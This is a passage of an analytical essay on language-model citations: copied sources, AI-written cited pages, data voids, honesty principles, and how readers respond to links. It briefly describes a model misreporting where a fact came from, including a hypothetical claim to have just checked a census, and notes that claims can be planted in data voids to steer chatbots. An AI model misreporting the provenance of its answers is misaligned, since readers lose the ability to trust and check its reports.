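The cost of mistaking copies for independent sources is easy to calculate. Suppose a reader considers a claim as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that any source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, each independent source then multiplies the odds by 4:

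three independent sources: 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or 64 to 1

three copies of one source: 1 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 98.5%, and odds of 4 to 1 are 80%. The copies add no evidence because they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

Readers seldom know which case they are in, and even a slight suspicion of copying is expensive. Let c be the chance that two of the three sources copied the third, and let each independent source make the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The odds are then

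[(1 − c) × 0.8³ + c × 0.8] ÷ [(1 − c) × 0.2³ + c × 0.2]

| Chance that the sources are copies | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | about 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | about 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A 10% chance of copying cuts the odds that the claim is true by more than two thirds, because copying is by far the most likely way for three sources to agree on a false claim. In real cases, a source may be only partly dependent on another. A journalist who read the name "Brazilian aardvark" on Wikipedia but rang a zoologist before printing it would have added real evidence. A reader who sees three links after a model's sentence can't tell these cases apart from the links alone.

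Copies also sway language models. In a further experiment, Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models conflicting claims from a government source and a social media account, then repeated the account's table. The repeated table still named the same account, and nothing else changed. The models' answers shifted towards the repeated claim by 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 now favoured it over the government's.

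Two different accounts with a table each had a similar effect, a shift of 34 points. But naming both accounts above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government source. So the models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

Telling models to ignore mere repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Additional training worked better. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect by almost 80% in one small model, which still favoured the government source. It is unknown whether this result applies to the web, because copies there are seldom word for word.

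The calculation also needs an estimate of each source's reliability, which is the factor of 4 here. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests that models are poor at making this estimate as well. When the researchers supplied unreliable evidence, the model's stated confidence did not properly reflect that the evidence was unreliable.

### Pages that models wrote

The citation loop behind the Brazilian aardvark took several people and about two years. Language models could shorten such loops, since one model can write a page that another soon cites.

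In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They collected 26,266 cited pages and could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classified about 16% of those as written by AI.

| Search engine | Share of cited pages classified as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
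| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share may be higher. Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, if a machine did write all of them. It flagged none of the 200 human texts in a test. The questions were all in English and relevant to the United States, so results may differ in other languages.

A machine-written page may be entirely accurate. The audit didn't check whether these pages were, and it didn't trace any false claim from one model to another. The more general problem is that a model writing a page without new reporting draws on other pages or on its training data, so its page doesn't independently confirm the fact. An ordinary citation wouldn't show this.

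Blocking a few large sites wouldn't help much either, because the 25 most cited websites supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages. The rest came from a great many other sites.

Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* warns of a spiral in which models add errors to Wikipedia and later models learn from them. In February 2026, contributors to the German edition voted 208 to 108 to ban text that language models had written or edited, except for carefully checked translations. The ban protects Wikidata indirectly, because many of its statements came from Wikipedia.

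### Subjects with few sources

If every claim needs a source, a model can say the most about well-documented subjects. On other subjects, it can say nothing or use weaker sources, and the Icelandic study shows the drawbacks of both.

Einarsson and colleagues also tested a version of the service that used only about 670 expert articles, most written between 2011 and 2013. Reviewers judged that it addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. Most of its failed answers were statements that the articles didn't contain enough information. The web version almost always found something to cite, but a third of its answers drew on a source that a reviewer considered unfit.

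Only about 370,000 people speak Icelandic, so there may be little reliable text in the language on a new political question. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Einarsson and colleagues point to earlier research that attributes chatbots' citations of a network of Russian propaganda sites mainly to data voids. Anyone who wants to plant a claim can look for a question that few reliable pages answer, as Germain in effect did with hot dogs.

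A fake shop has less to compete with when only a handful of pages mention the real company. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test in which three chatbots answered questions about where to buy 151 brands. Fake or otherwise risky shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. More than half of those answers recommended the shop, and smaller brands seemed to suffer most.

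Scarcity also affects who gets credit. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who wrote each quotation in a set. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name. Even the strongest models were right only about a quarter of the time.

They then compared similarly famous authors of different races and genders. All 11 models still credited white authors, and white men in particular, correctly more often.

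Another test showed that a model may not name a source even when it has been given one. The researchers supplied a quotation with its author's name and asked for a summary of the context in which the author wrote it. The models often left the name out, and they did so more often for some groups of authors than for others. A single omission isn't an error, because the question didn't ask for the name, but equally famous authors should have been omitted about equally often.

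A language model favours what its training data repeats. In *Wikidata Vector Database*, Wikimedia Deutschland argues that Wikidata can counteract this bias because it "represents each statement only once", however popular the subject.

Wikidata handles repeated claims well. A thousand websites that mention the Brazilian aardvark would carry no more weight in it than one. A model can also look up an obscure Nigerian novelist's date of birth as directly as Shakespeare's, if an editor has entered it.

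That condition is the weak point, because editors enter and source facts about some subjects more thoroughly than others, as the gap between Brazilian and French paintings showed. Storing each statement once evens out only how often facts appear. The searchable copy of Wikidata also leaves out every item without a Wikipedia article, and those items are probably less well known on average. A system can still find them through the ordinary search, but only if it has a name to search for.

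Using machines to fill the gaps can do harm in a small language. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had so few competent editors that incorrect machine translations overwhelmed it, and Wikimedia Deutschland notes that it has since closed. A contributor to the Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, considers AI a great help but insists that people must check every article. The number of people available to check articles may matter more than the quality of the software.

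### Errors without an editor

Wikidata is open to all these failures. Its references can lead to a mistaken book or to a newspaper that copied Wikipedia, and its coverage follows the interests of its volunteers. Compared with Wikidata, a language model mainly lacks the means to find and fix these problems.

No one chooses the sources a language model cites. Its citations depend on a search engine, a prompt and the model's weights, and small changes to any of these can alter the result. On Wikidata, an editor who cites a quiz website for Balzac's death has made a decision that others can question, and even a bot that adds a million references has an operator who picked the database.

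Einarsson and colleagues found that their service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. A few days later, the same model with almost the same prompt cited it 50 times on the same questions. The main known difference was that the model had to return its citations as a structured list in the second run. No one had decided to leave RÚV out, so there was no decision to appeal.

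A model's answers also have no public history. Randall could date the invented name to July 2008 because Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, and Wikidata does the same. If a chatbot starts giving a false date, outsiders can't look up when that began or what changed. They may not even notice the change, because each user sees a separate answer and the next answer may cite different pages.

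Like a chatbot, Wikidata can spread a mistake widely, because Google and voice assistants draw on it. But an editor can correct Wikidata's single record for everyone. A reader can get a chatbot to give Balzac's date of death as 18 August 1850 by showing it a scholarly biography, but it may still give the next person the 19th and link to the quiz.

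## What a model should say about its sources and dates

A chatbot's developers have to decide in advance how it should present a doubtful source or an old figure, because nobody edits its answers one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honesty in their published descriptions of how their models should behave. But a general rule of honesty doesn't specify how much a model should write about where a fact came from and when it was true.

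### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's description of how its models should behave is called the Model Spec. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised the document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

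A model can state a fact correctly and still misreport where it got it. For example, it might give Peoria's correct population from memory but write that it has just checked the census.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 18 August 2026 include an earlier revision that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". False premises and unsupported ones call for different replies. If a user asks how Balzac spent the evening before his death on 19 August 1850, the date is wrong and the model should correct it. If a user asks why Peoria's population passed 200,000, the premise may well be true, and a model without a source for that figure can only say that it couldn't confirm it. To choose between these replies, the model needs to know what its sources establish about the user's claims as well as its own.

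OpenAI also ranks its instructions by how easily people can override them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, while context alone can override a "guideline". In the February 2025 version, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" was a user-level default and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. A request for a one-line answer could therefore justify dropping a caveat, but not stating a falsehood. The October 2026 revision left the hierarchy essentially unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), but individual rules may have moved within it.

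Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says that it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on rules of action. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's testing report on Claude Mythos Preview, divides honesty into truthfulness, calibration and non-deception. A truthful model asserts only what it believes. A calibrated one expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. A non-deceptive one avoids creating false impressions, for instance through framing.

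These principles don't settle whether a link means that the page supports the claim or that the claim came from the page. If a model answers from memory and then links to a page that agrees, the link is honest as evidence for the claim but misleads readers who take the page to be where the model got it. The principle against deception applies under either meaning, but a model can't follow it until somebody decides which meaning a link has.

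Truthfulness and calibration also offer weak protection against outdated facts. A model that confidently names Hall as mayor two years after Hall left office may be reporting exactly what it learned. It hasn't clearly broken either principle, but the reader still gets the wrong name. A rule about dates would have to cover the age of the model's evidence as well as its beliefs.

Remarks about sources also make answers longer, which conflicts with OpenAI's efforts to make them more concise. OpenAI's release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that was meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it also made GPT-6's chat answers more concise for some users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined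 answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The complaint is about the Spec in general, but it would apply here too, because almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't invent a source, and the harder question is which true details about a source it may leave out.

### A record behind a short answer

One approach is to separate what a system stores from what it shows. Wikidata does this when a simple query returns a bare number while the full record stays available. The following example shows how a model might do the same.

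Someone asks whether Peoria, Arizona, is bigger than Tempe and how Peoria got its name. The system reads the census counts for both cities. It also finds a newer figure for Peoria on a property site that gives no date, and it has some information about the name from its training. The census figures in this example are real, but the property site and its figure are invented.

| Claim | Source | How obtained | Valid time | Source date | Known dispute or dependence |
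|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoria had 190,985 inhabitants | 2020 census | Read now | 1 April 2020 | 2021 | A later revision gives 190,991; the city's own profile rounds the census figure |
| Tempe had 180,587 inhabitants | 2020 census | Read now | 1 April 2020 | 2021 | Later revisions give 184,208 and 184,210 |
| Peoria had more inhabitants than Tempe | The two claims above | Inferred | 1 April 2020 | None of its own | True on the revised figures too |
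| Peoria has over 200,000 inhabitants | A property site | Read now | Unclear | Unknown | No second source found |
| Settlers from Peoria, Illinois, named the city | None identified | Remembered | Doesn't expire | Unknown | Unknown |

From this record the model could write:

> Peoria was bigger at the last census, in April 2020, with 190,985 people to Tempe's 180,587. The only newer figure I found for Peoria, over 200,000, comes from an undated property site, so I wouldn't rely on it. I believe settlers from Peoria, Illinois, named the city, but that's from memory and I haven't checked it.

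A link to the census would follow the first sentence. Besides the facts, the answer includes three details from the record: the date of the count, the poor quality of the newer source, and the lack of any source for the name. It includes the date because the user asked which city *is* bigger, and the evidence is more than six years old. The other two details warn the user about claims that look just like the first one but have much less evidence to support them.

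Everything else stays in the record, for different reasons:

- **The revised populations.** Peoria leads on both sets of figures. If the user had asked how much bigger it was, the revisions would belong in the answer, because they cut the lead from 10,398 to about 6,800.
- **The city's profile and the revised figure for Peoria as extra sources.** Both go back to the census, so neither is independent of it.
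- **The year the census results came out.** A reader could easily mistake 2021 for the year of the count.
- **The label "inferred".** Both numbers are in the sentence, so the reader can repeat the comparison.
- **The model's training cutoff.** It would add nothing to the claim about the name, since a later event can't change who named the city.

A model should include a detail if it might change what the user believes or does. In a passage of the current Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly asks the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information". The passage is about understanding people's intentions, but it applies to citations as well. The same record should therefore produce different answers for different users. A town planner whose grant depends on a threshold of 200,000 needs to hear about every figure in the table.

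The property site's number is worth including because it shows that the census count is probably out of date, although a reader may remember the figure and forget the warning. If the weak source's claim had been that a named person committed fraud, the harm of repeating it would outweigh that benefit, and the model should leave it out or look for a better source. The system can also use the weak entry to see where another search would help most. The Census Bureau publishes annual estimates, and one of those would make the property site unnecessary.

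A model has three honest options for a claim it remembers: label it as memory, look for a source, or drop it. A label is enough for the origin of a city's name but not for the dose of a medicine, because the reader can't safely act on "I believe". If the model searches and finds a page that agrees, it should record the claim as "remembered, then confirmed".

The record is only as reliable as the software and model that fill it in. Software can log which pages the system opened, so "read now" need not depend on the model's own account. But opening a page doesn't prove that the model used it, and the experiments on citing from memory suggest that the model can't be trusted to report whether it did. "No second source found" means only that the search didn't find one, and a system that searches badly will find few disputes. The last of the six columns is therefore the most likely to look complete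 but be wrong.

### What readers do with citations

All of this assumes that readers respond sensibly when one claim has a link and another has a warning. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) examined how readers respond to links. Silvello reports that people over-trusted answers with citations even when the citations were random. Silvello doesn't give the size of the effect, so this report shows that a link can raise trust for no good reason, but not how often this misleads people.

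A link that the reader doesn't open should often have no effect at all. By Bayes' theorem, seeing a citation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(citation | claim is true) ÷ P(citation | claim is false)

If a system attaches a link to everything it writes, its true and false claims are equally likely to have one, so a link doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. If it cited 80% of its true claims and only 40% of its false ones, a link would double those odds. An unopened link is therefore evidence only when the system withholds links from claims it can't support. Random citations don't meet this condition, but readers apparently treated them as evidence anyway.

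Singha Roy and colleagues warn, citing Li and Aral (2025) among others, that people increasingly rely on research reports written by models instead of reading the sources, even when the reports misrepresent those sources. Readers could catch such errors by opening the links.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether more detail helps, using PaperTrail, the interface that breaks an answer into claims and matches each with evidence. They recruited scientists and engineers at NASA, none of whom knew the source papers well. Each participant edited two drafts written by a model, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage. The first draft was a 300-word comparison of four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against its likely critics. Roughly half the participants started with each interface, so practice shouldn't explain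 the differences between the two.

The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, for reasons such as rushing through without using the tools or experiencing long system delays. The results below are for the other 26.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the model's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
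| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.44), and the interface became harder to use. Reliance hardly moved. The researchers measured it by comparing the words of the draft with those of the edited version, after removing common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ length of the longer version)

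A score of 0.75 means people changed the equivalent of about a quarter of the words. They did so whether or not the screen showed them which claims lacked support.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface may have used up the attention that editing required, or that the display made some people trust the model more and others less. The participants were unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, so scientists working on their own papers might behave differently. A sample of 26 may also be too small to detect a modest change in editing. The measure counts edits regardless of their importance, so somebody who corrected only one crucial number would score as relying almost entirely on the draft.

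There is a more basic difficulty with both experiments as a guide to design. Neither more trust nor less trust is good in itself. What matters is whether readers accept true claims and reject false ones, which one could measure as

discrimination = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted

Suppose links raise readers' acceptance of true claims from 70% to 80% and of false claims from 50% to 60%. Readers now trust the claims more, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones, since the difference is still 20 points. PaperTrail could likewise have lowered trust in good and bad claims equally.

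Martin-Boyle and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the team behind TDBench) that measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers whether or not they were correct, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported it on right ones. This is the best evidence in favour of citations. It's compatible with the result on random citations, because readers can use a verifiable source, unlike a random link, to catch an error.

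### How much to cite

People who want a citation on every claim argue that nobody knows in advance which claims are wrong. A model that could reliably identify its own errors would correct them. If it cites only some claims, the errors may be among the others, which the reader has no source to check against. Selective citation also lets the model or its developer choose which claims to cite, and nobody can easily audit those choices, because a missing link looks the same whether the claim was obvious or the source was embarrassing.

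Another reason to cite everything is to credit the people who collected the data, which matters even if readers never open the links. Silvello fears that systems will come to use structured data on a large scale without attributing it. Silvello also conjectures that the problem perpetuates itself, because models are trained on few proper citations of data and so write few, and later models are presumably trained on that text. If models cited sources only when this helped the reader, many of the people who collected the data would go uncredited.

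Many citations can make a weak claim look as well founded as a strong one. The chatbots in the test of voting information gave about ten citations per answer and still got many answers wrong. Singha Roy and colleagues found "smoothed" conclusions, which went further than the evidence, in heavily cited reports.

But the same study gives little support to the idea that fewer citations would help. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, with a correlation of 0.37 that narrowly missed statistical significance. Within any one system, the correlation was only 0.03. Gemini Deep Research cited a great deal and overstated a great deal, but its conclusions were no more careful when it cited fewer sources. The number of citations seems to be a feature of certain systems rather than the cause of their errors.

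Critics of dense citation usually prefer that a model state its confidence and cite sources where it matters. Stating confidence is useful for claims that have no source, such as the origin of Peoria's name, but it gives the reader different information from a citation. If a model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it holds with 90% confidence are true, but the reader can't tell which are false. A citation lets the reader check a particular claim but doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true.

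The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which highlighting a model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often slowed them down and didn't reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model. Stated confidence helps least with outdated facts, because a model can give an old name as confidently as a current one.

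A model that cites sources "where it matters" might cite the claims it can support best, in which case a link is a good sign. Or it might cite the claims that most need checking, such as surprising figures and disputed dates, in which case the links mark the riskiest parts of the answer. Both policies are reasonable, but readers who treat every link as a mark of quality would be more misled by the second. The model can prevent this by briefly stating a source's weakness, as in "comes from an undated property site".

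Much of the disagreement is about what to display, and it shrinks once a system keeps a full record. The arguments about error and credit are reasons to keep a source for every claim, which a record can do without a link after every phrase. Silvello points out that a system can cite a fact only if it has kept the connection between the words it wrote and the data it retrieved. A later search for a page that agrees with the claim can't recover that connection. A system that stores it can show it on request to readers and to programs that check answers or count credit.

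However, showing detail only on request doesn't guarantee that people will look at it. PaperTrail was built in layers, with an overview bar first, then individual claims, then the evidence for each claim. Its users still found it harder to use and didn't do more editing. The short answer about Peoria puts two warnings in the sentences themselves, so readers don't have to click to see them. That is probably an improvement for a three-sentence answer. In a report of 200 claims, it would put a warning in every other line, and readers would soon skip them.

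The sensible default therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI's healthcare versions of its models, which Releasebot lists under 24 November 2026, can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. A doctor comparing treatments has reason to want a source for each finding and has time to open some of them. A voter who asks for a registration deadline needs one link to the election office and the name of the election the deadline applies to. If someone asks where Peoria's name comes from, the model can just say that it is answering from memory.
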